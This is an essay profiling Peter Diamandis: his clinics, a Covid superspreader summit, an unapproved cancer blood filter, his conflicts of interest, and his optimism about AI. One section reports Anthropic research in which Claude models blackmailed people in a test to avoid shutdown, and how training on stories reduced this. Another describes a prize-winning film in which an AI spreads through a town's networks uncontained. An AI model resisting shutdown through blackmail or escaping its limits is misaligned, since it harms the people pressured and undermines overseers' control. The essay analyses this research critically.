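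Diamandis founded Covaxx in 2020 to develop a Covid vaccine, together with Mei Mei Hu and Lou Reese, the married couple who ran the biotech company United Biomedical. Covaxx became Vaxxinity, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2021 and left the exchange in 2024. Its Covid vaccine never reached the American market.

Fountain Life is the company closest to his daily work. He founded it around 2020 with the motivational speaker Tony Robbins and two doctors, and he is its executive chairman. It sells a yearly day of tests, including a full-body MRI scan, a CT scan of the heart's arteries and genome sequencing. In 2024 it had four centres, and 1,500 people were paying $19,500 a year for its top membership. A year later, Friend reported five centres, 2,600 patients and a fee of $21,500. An $85,000 programme adds treatments such as plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of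 the blood.

One client, the hotelier Sam Nazarian, learned from the tests that he had a brain aneurysm, and he had surgery a month later. But scanning healthy people also produces false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 clients have a hidden cancer, and a scan finds nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. About 59 people would then be told they might have cancer, and about 50 of them wouldn't have it. Some of those 50 would have biopsies or operations they didn't need. Only large trials could show whether the nine early discoveries outweigh this harm. In the WNYC radio interview *Selling Eternal Life*, Friend said that nobody had yet quite proved that Fountain Life's clients live longer.

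Diamandis invests through Bold Capital, a venture firm with $600 million under investment. In 2024 the Los Angeles Times reported that a third of its investments were in longevity and other health start-ups. Friend's figure for 2025 is about 60 per cent, so the firm either bought heavily or began to define health more broadly. Friend also reports a more than fifteenfold gain on paper in three holdings, none of which sells a treatment for ageing: Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, Figure AI, which makes robots, and Colossal Biosciences, which tries to bring back extinct animals. Bold's managing partner, Teymour Boutros-Ghali, told Friend that investors "are very happy that we don't do all of Peter's deals".

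### The January 2021 summit

Diamandis held the Abundance360 summit in person in January 2021, when intensive-care units in Southern California were full. The state had banned gatherings in early December. The Open Notebook's *Storygram*, which reprints Eileen Guo's investigation for MIT Technology Review, quotes a November email in which Singularity's head of content warned him of "a PR crisis waiting to happen". About 30 paying members attended, and speakers, staff and technicians brought the total to at least 84.

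Diamandis relied on testing to keep people at the conference safe. Everyone took a test before travelling, another on arrival and one every morning, while members mostly went without masks. Daily Journal (2021) reports that 451 of the 452 results were negative, and that the one person who tested positive beforehand stayed away. But Diamandis had not asked anyone to quarantine first, and a test can detect the virus only once there is enough of it in the nose or throat. A guest who caught Covid on the flight could therefore test negative for days and then start infecting others during the conference.

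The first positive result came two days after the in-person sessions ended. Twelve of 30 members, four of nine speakers and five of ten staff caught the virus, or 43 per cent of the three groups combined. None of the 35-person audio-visual crew did. They wore masks throughout and kept to a corner of the office, so the effects of masks and distance can't be separated, but the difference suggests that ordinary precautions would have worked. Guo counted 32 cases including family members, and Diamandis told her that even this was probably too low.

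Diamandis was among those infected. In a blog post about the outbreak on 12 February, he wrote "I was wrong" and accepted that negative tests had made people careless and that masks and distancing work. He wouldn't tell Guo on the record whether he had known that the event broke state rules. He admitted that nobody on his team had reported the cases to the health department, and said this was because they were ill. A Culver City official said the summit had probably violated the orders, but the city didn't plan a fine.

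Four days after the event, the organisers invited attendees to a webinar with Matt Cook, an anaesthetist who had advised Diamandis on holding the summit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Cook recommended inhaling amniotic fluid and colloidal silver, that attendees received order forms, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes seven of the suggested treatments as fraudulent. The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products* adds that the session covered peptide injections, which Fountain Life sold, and that one of the company's business partners promised members "good prices".

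The webinar is harder to excuse than the summit because it offered unproven remedies to people who had just caught Covid at Diamandis's event, and his own company stood to profit. At the summit, Diamandis took the same risk as his guests when he trusted the tests, and he later admitted the mistake.

### ExThera's blood filter

In December 2024 Diamandis told two hundred doctors and scientists at the Buck Institute that Fountain Life's clients would get early access to a blood filter that can "filter out metastatic cancer". ExThera Medical, a Californian company, made the device to remove bacteria and viruses from blood as it is pumped out of the body and back in. The FDA authorised it for emergency use against Covid in April 2020. ExThera hoped it would also catch the tumour cells that travel through the blood and start new growths. According to Futurism, the evidence was a Croatian study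 of 12 patients that was not led by an oncologist.

A month after the speech, Carreyrou (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Startup Claimed Device Cured Cancer, Then Patients Died* on a clinic that used the filter in Antigua, outside American regulators' jurisdiction. The clinic had treated about two dozen cancer patients at $45,000 a round, and at least six had died. It had no oncologist on site, and patients were told to avoid chemotherapy. The patients were already gravely ill, so their deaths don't prove that the filter killed them. But chemotherapy might have extended the lives of any who gave it up for the filter.

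ExThera replied that patients knew the treatment was experimental. The clinic's operator defended the filter as a promising therapy in Antigua News Room's *Quadrant Clinical Care Addresses Concerns Over Blood Filtering Therapy*. Diamandis told Friend that the report had "paused a lot of Fountain Life's plans" with the company, and added, "they've also had some incredible breakthroughs."

The case against ExThera has since grown much stronger. In March 2026 its former chief regulatory officer agreed to plead guilty to hiding reportable harms from the FDA, including the deaths of two Antigua patients. According to the Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*, the company itself agreed to pay a $750,000 penalty, forfeit about $5.7 million and meet compliance duties for three years in return for deferred prosecution. The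 department noted that ExThera had few operations left. In *ExThera Has Reached a Resolution with the U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), the company blames a former employee and complains of "prejudicial characterizations" in the media.

Diamandis could not have found the hidden deaths in the FDA's records, but he could have checked the filter's legal status. In June 2024 he had assured the Los Angeles Times that, for anything given to people, his team looks for "the appropriate FDA approvals" and "strong published science", but the filter had neither for cancer. The FDA's warning letter *ExThera Medical Corporation* (2026) shows that the company acknowledged in July 2024 that the agency had not approved the device for any use. Two months later, at one of Diamandis's Platinum events in San Diego, ExThera's chief medical officer told the audience that it was approved for Covid. It had only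 the emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence, and the FDA revoked that in November 2025 at ExThera's request.

### Conflicts of interest

Diamandis often has several interests in the same company. The clearest example in Friend's profile is Immunis, which develops an injection made from substances that stem cells release. Bold had invested in Immunis, and Diamandis had presented it to investors on a Platinum Trip. Its head, Hans Keirstead, was a Fountain Life client and a member of the Abundance community. Fountain Life was about to try the injection on two hundred patients, including Diamandis, and Immunis had entered XPRIZE Healthspan. The injection may well work, since in an early trial elderly people with arthritic knees gained 6 per cent in leg muscle. But Diamandis would be praising it to patients as an investor, a clinic owner and the chairman of the prize Immunis hopes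 to win.

XPRIZE decided it needed a formal barrier between Diamandis and the contest. "We had to legally remove Peter," Jamie Justice, who runs the contest, told Friend. Diamandis has no say in the judging, and he agreed to donate his $250,000 salary as executive chairman to the prize for five years.

Diamandis admits the conflicts and says in his defence that he discloses them. While Friend was following him at a conference, he told Keirstead that he would push for a merger between another of Keirstead's companies and one that Diamandis had co-founded. "I'm a walking conflict of interest, but I announce them!" he said, adding that the success of the ideas matters more than who makes a little money. Disclosure is a reasonable answer to investors, who can look at a company's accounts and discount his enthusiasm, but it is much less useful to a patient with advanced cancer, who can't easily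 tell whether a blood filter works and may not have time to find out.

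## Abundance and AI: the Moonshots podcast and the case for optimism

Diamandis justifies his prizes, companies and conferences by arguing that technology can make scarce goods such as energy, health care and education cheap enough for everyone. He calls this abundance. He and the writer Steven Kotler set out the argument in *Abundance* (2012) and updated it in *We Are as Gods* (2026). The first half of the new book extends the original case, and the second half covers how to cope with the changes AI brings.

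### The abundance argument

The argument is that living standards have risen for two centuries, mainly because technology makes scarce things plentiful, and that AI will speed this up. On this view, the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, therefore outweigh its risks.

The evidence for the first step is strong. *We Are as Gods* has an appendix of about a hundred charts, which show child mortality falling, life expectancy doubling and literacy spreading. Diamandis concedes that abundance has also caused problems, including microplastics, obesity and depression.

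The physicist and journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future in his book *More Everything Forever*. Brian Keating, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, put Becker's critique to Diamandis on 1 June 2026 in an interview for the podcast Into the Impossible, *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026). Keating summarized Becker as saying that technology billionaires are trying to build the world they saw on *Star Trek* when they were nine, and that their utopia will end in dystopia. "Oh My God, what a loser," Diamandis replied, and a moment later asked the man's name. He then pointed to his charts and asked where the gains had come from if not from technology, and whether humans had become smarter or politicians better.

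This is a good answer to someone who denies that life has improved. But Becker's complaint, as Keating put it, is about who is choosing the future and where it will lead, and falling child mortality is little evidence about either.

Diamandis also told Keating that technology is "the only force that takes scarcity and makes it abundant", which is too strong. A vaccine saves a child only if somebody pays for it and delivers it, and literacy spread largely because governments built schools and made children attend them. strategy+business similarly complained that the story of the X Prize tends to leave out NASA. Most of the gains probably needed new technology, but if they also needed working institutions, faster technology won't be enough to repeat them.

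Diamandis illustrates the third step with sunlight. It reaches the Earth's surface at several thousand times the rate at which people use energy, so all that was scarce was a cheap way to collect it, which solar panels now provide. He reasons the same way about metals in asteroids, though these, unlike sunlight, have to be fetched. Some goods stay scarce whatever engineers do. Cheap electricity doesn't create more land in the middle of a city, and housing is many families' largest expense.

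AI matters to the argument because almost everything people make requires some thinking. In Yusof (2026), *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity*, a March interview, Diamandis predicts that AI will solve "almost every problem we have". He told Keating that the cost of running AI models had fallen by about 99 per cent in a year, which would turn a $100 task into a $1 task. But cheaper thinking reduces only the part of a product's cost that comes from thinking. If design and planning make up a fifth of the cost of a house, making them free would save at most a fifth, unless the AI also found ways to use less labour and material.

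### Who gets the gains, and what the past can't show

Keating cited an estimate by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that humans would begin to add negative economic value in about 800 days, or around August 2028. "I would not disagree with that," Diamandis said. He added that chips, energy and infrastructure were already driving most of the economic return.

Together, these two statements raise a serious problem for the abundance argument. Most people get their share of the economy through wages. If their work loses its value while chips and power stations earn the returns, the gains will go to the owners of those assets unless governments redistribute them. Diamandis pointed to Elon Musk's idea of a "universal high income" but didn't explain to Keating who would pay for it.

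The final step, from past gains to the safety of AGI, is the hardest to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on advanced AI is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a thesis that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Diamandis's charts can't show which of them is right, because they record the effects of technologies that humanity survived, none of which was more intelligent than its makers.

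A record of survival can also mislead. If the risk of human extinction had been 1 per cent a year since 1826, humanity would have had about a 13 per cent chance of lasting until now. Anyone alive today would still look back on two hundred years without an extinction. The case for AI's safety therefore has to rest on evidence about AI, though none of this shows that AI is dangerous.

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, raised another objection in Moonshots' *AI Panel Discussion* (2024), which Diamandis moderated. He argued that the benefits and risks come from the same abilities, since an AI that can teach biology can also explain how to make a biological weapon. If he is right, nobody can simply keep the benefits and leave out the risks. Diamandis gave Keating no probability of disaster, so it is unclear how large a risk he thinks the benefits outweigh.

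### The Moonshots podcast

Diamandis makes most of his public comments on AI on his podcast, *Moonshots*. In its 36th episode, Moonshots' *Stability AI Founder* (2023), he and Mostaque discussed a petition to halt AI training. The show, then also called *Moonshots and Mindsets*, had reached that episode by April 2023 and released about 60 more over the following year. At that pace, it would have started in the second half of 2022. It now comes out about twice a week.

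Diamandis has three regular co-hosts, whom he calls the Moonshot Mates. Salim Ismail founded the business network OpenExO, Dave Blundin runs the venture firm Link Ventures, and Alexander Wissner-Gross is a computer scientist. They disagree with him on some points, and episode titles often describe the news they discussed, so the titles are a poor guide to what Diamandis thinks. Some guests disagree more openly. A June 2025 debate with Kotler and the former Google executive Mo Gawdat included both the opinion that AI was "massively overhyped" and the opinion that it was underhyped (Moonshots, 2025).

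The show also advertises Diamandis's businesses. The notes to the Moonshots episode *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026) list Fountain Life, his chain of clinics, among the sponsors, and notes to other episodes invite listeners to apply to a fund he runs with Blundin. Google sponsors the podcast too. His clinics, fund and sponsors all gain when listeners share his optimism, though this doesn't make it insincere, since he held these views long before the podcast existed.

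His best-known guest is Musk, whose interview came out in January 2026. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," Musk said, because AI and robots would soon provide whatever people wanted. He also predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts his retirement advice with a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had enough emergency savings for three months. Even someone who thinks Musk is probably right has good reason to keep saving, because saving unnecessarily is a much smaller risk than being poor for decades if he is wrong.

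### Wisdom, forks and jobs

Keating asked where people could find artificial wisdom, as opposed to intelligence. Diamandis replied that village elders are wise because they have seen many situations and know how they tend to end. He said an AI could simulate a hundred billion situations and identify which choice has the best outcome. He compared this with SpaceX's Starship, which improves because engineers fit it with sensors and feed the data into simulations.

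Keating thinks wisdom also takes judgement and a body. Einstein's insight about gravity began with imagining how it would feel to fall in a lift. Keating and a student gave language models data on Mercury's orbit to see whether the models could work out what Einstein had, but they failed.

A more basic difficulty with Diamandis's proposal is that a simulation can rank outcomes only after somebody has decided what counts as a good one, and people consult the wise partly because they are unsure about that. Running a hundred billion simulations may not help much either, because if the model is wrong about how people react to losing their jobs, it will repeat the mistake in every one. Starship's engineers can check their predictions against the next flight, but a society can't live through the same period several times to test its own.

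Diamandis also expects humanity to divide in five ways, which he calls the five forks:

- People will use AI to create things, or sit back and consume what it makes for them.
- They will accept treatments that greatly extend life, or live a normal span.
- They will settle in space, or stay on Earth.
- They will connect their brains to computers, or decline to.
- They will upload their minds, or remain biological.

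He describes this as humanity splitting into new species, though only the settlers could become one in the biological sense, because a small, isolated population on Mars could in time evolve separately.

The notes to The James Altucher Show's *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic* (2026) summarise Diamandis's view that the great divide will be between creators and consumers, more than between rich and poor. But at least three of the forks depend on things that may be very expensive, at least at first, so some people may have a normal lifespan because they can't afford longevity treatment rather than by choice.

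Diamandis takes fears about work seriously. He told Keating that people's worry about finding a job is "very real", and told Yusof that there would be "a lot of turbulence" because people have relied on employment for stability. His main advice is to develop a curious and purposeful mindset, and he is working on a company to reinvent high school and college. That mindset may help people find new work, but it won't provide an income while they look. So far the job losses seem limited. In August 2026 the Moonshots hosts discussed a finding that only 4 per cent of companies were cutting jobs because of AI.

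### Slowing down

Diamandis told Yusof in March 2026 that technological progress has no "velocity knob". Six months later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. According to Goertzel, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in his support, and the White House pushed back.

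Moonshots had recorded an episode called "Should we slow down AI progress?" two days before the essay, with Mostaque as a guest, and the hosts discussed the subject again on 16 September. Diamandis set out his own thinking on 30 November in a newsletter, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (2026). He wrote that what the leading companies build and release over the next 18 months will probably shape the century, and he called for ten steps to limit the harm and increase the benefits. He wanted AI companies and governments to make containment possible (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set), improve alignment (making it pursue the aims its makers and users intend) and "quell the pandemic of fear".

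By November Diamandis was counting on governments to act, a considerable change of emphasis from June. He had told Keating then that he avoided regulation, policy and politics as much as he could, and that he would simply ask an AI to make his projects lawful.

He still treats fear itself as a problem. He argues in the newsletter that the brain gives ten times more attention to bad news than to good, so fear becomes the default. This bias may explain why frightening stories spread, but it doesn't show whether any particular warning is true. Amodei and Altman are responding to systems their own companies have built, and a better public mood wouldn't make those systems safer.

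### Do dystopian films misalign AI?

Diamandis blames some of the fear on Hollywood, which he says teaches people to expect *The Terminator*. He told Keating that such films also affect AI, and that "we were literally training AI to be misaligned". According to him, Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed people in 96 per cent of cases when they threatened to shut it down, and the company traced this to dystopian films in the training data.

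He is partly right. The threats took place in a fictional test scenario, and 96 per cent was the highest rate any Claude model reached. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test, so the company had fixed this behaviour before Diamandis described it.

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, and its developers then train it to behave well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, attribute the behavior mostly to gaps in the second stage. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, but in the test it had to act on its own using software tools. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories. It most likely learned this from science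 fiction. Anthropic's post on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, refers to "internet text", a much wider category than films.

There is good evidence that stories affect how AI models behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented stories about well-behaved AIs. Misaligned behaviour fell significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which also included documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

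Other methods also worked well. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people with ethical dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The story experiments added good examples without removing the frightening ones, so they don't show how much difference it would make if the frightening ones had never existed. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, agrees with Diamandis that the thousands of frightening stories are a problem, because language models are so sensitive to the conventions of fiction.

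### The Future Vision XPRIZE and Moonshots LIVE

Diamandis's remedy is a film competition, the Future Vision XPRIZE. He started it with Google, the investor Cathie Wood, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Entrants submitted a written outline and a three-minute trailer, made with or without AI, for a film about a hopeful future. Diamandis wanted to "flood YouTube" with ten thousand positive storylines to influence both viewers and the AI models later trained on them.

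The competition drew about 2,500 entries, but it is much more likely to influence people than AI. If each trailer contained 450 words of speech, the entries would total roughly 1.5 million tokens, about a tenth as many as the stories in Anthropic's smaller experiment. Anthropic also used its stories in a separate round of training, whereas text from the trailers would be a tiny part of a new model's training data.

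XPRIZE announced the winner on 25 September 2026 at Moonshots LIVE, a one-day event in Los Angeles with 1,500 seats. Diamandis hosted it but didn't judge. The grand prize went to *The Gifted*, by a filmmaker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. In the story, an 11-year-old boy uses his dead mother's texts, voice and diary to recreate her as an AI, which starts to affect the world in unexpected ways (Mega, 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*). Four runners-up received $100,000 each.

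The winner gets $100,000 for the screenplay and $2.5 million towards making the film. Before the event, Moonshots LIVE's *An invitation from befores & afters* called the $2.5 million a grant, but Mega reports that it is an equity investment. That would normally give the investors a share of any profit. The amount is far less than the "fifteen plus million dollars" that Diamandis told Keating he would probably commit. The organisers hope to raise at least another $1 million from the public.

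*The Gifted* is an odd model for a well-behaved AI. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), the boy's creation emerges across the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone. It is kind, but if a real AI spread through a town's networks without permission, its developers would call that a containment failure, which Diamandis was asking companies to prevent two months later.

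The Build with Gemini XPRIZE, a $2 million contest named after Google's AI model, also ended at Moonshots LIVE. Teams had 90 days to start a business that used AI, and XPRIZE required real customers and revenue. Polyfork, by Lucas Martinic, won the $500,000 first prize, according to XPRIZE (2026). Like the genome contest that XPRIZE cancelled in 2013, the contest offered a prize for something the market already rewards. Through it, Google got thousands of developers to try its tools.

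### Testing his forecasts

Several of Diamandis's recent predictions have deadlines.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI overcomes the limits in mathematics and the sciences | June 2026 | Mid-2031 | Well ahead in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Humans add negative economic value (Mostaque's forecast, which Diamandis accepts) | June 2026 | August 2028 | Open |
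| Annual economic growth reaches 10 per cent, then 100 per cent (Musk's forecast, which Diamandis repeats) | June 2026 | 2028, then about 2030 | Open |
| No company in any industry looks the same | March 2026 | March 2031 | Too vague to score |

The growth forecast is the most extreme. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, but at 100 per cent it doubles every year. Factories, power stations and houses would have to multiply almost as fast as software.

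Diamandis's forecast for mathematics looks much better than it did in June. He and Wissner-Gross had written a paper, *Solve Everything*, on how AI could work through one science after another by measuring itself against benchmarks and improving rapidly. Wissner-Gross said that "math is cooked". Diamandis told Keating that AI would "crush" the limits in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science within five years, but admitted that this was partly a belief he couldn't prove. Keating doubted it, saying that AI couldn't even reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By early September the Moonshots hosts were discussing Anthropic's proof of that theorem and OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime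 numbers, found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematics is the easiest of these fields for AI to advance quickly, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment or a clinical trial. The proofs are strong evidence that Diamandis was right about AI's reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how soon medicine will follow.

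Keating finally asked Diamandis what would falsify his thesis, and whether it would count if AI could never prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Diamandis said it would not. He argued that AI was already the best diagnostician and could be the best teacher, so it would still have a profound effect even if it never improved again. He conceded that "we need more intelligence" to make the effect a hundred times greater.

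Diamandis defended a much smaller claim than the one Keating asked about. AI can be useful today without solving almost every problem or making health care and education cheap for everyone, and he named no result that would count against those larger claims. He was more precise about longevity, giving Friend a target and a deadline. A similar test for abundance would be whether a typical family spends a smaller share of its income on housing, health care and education in 2031 than it does now.
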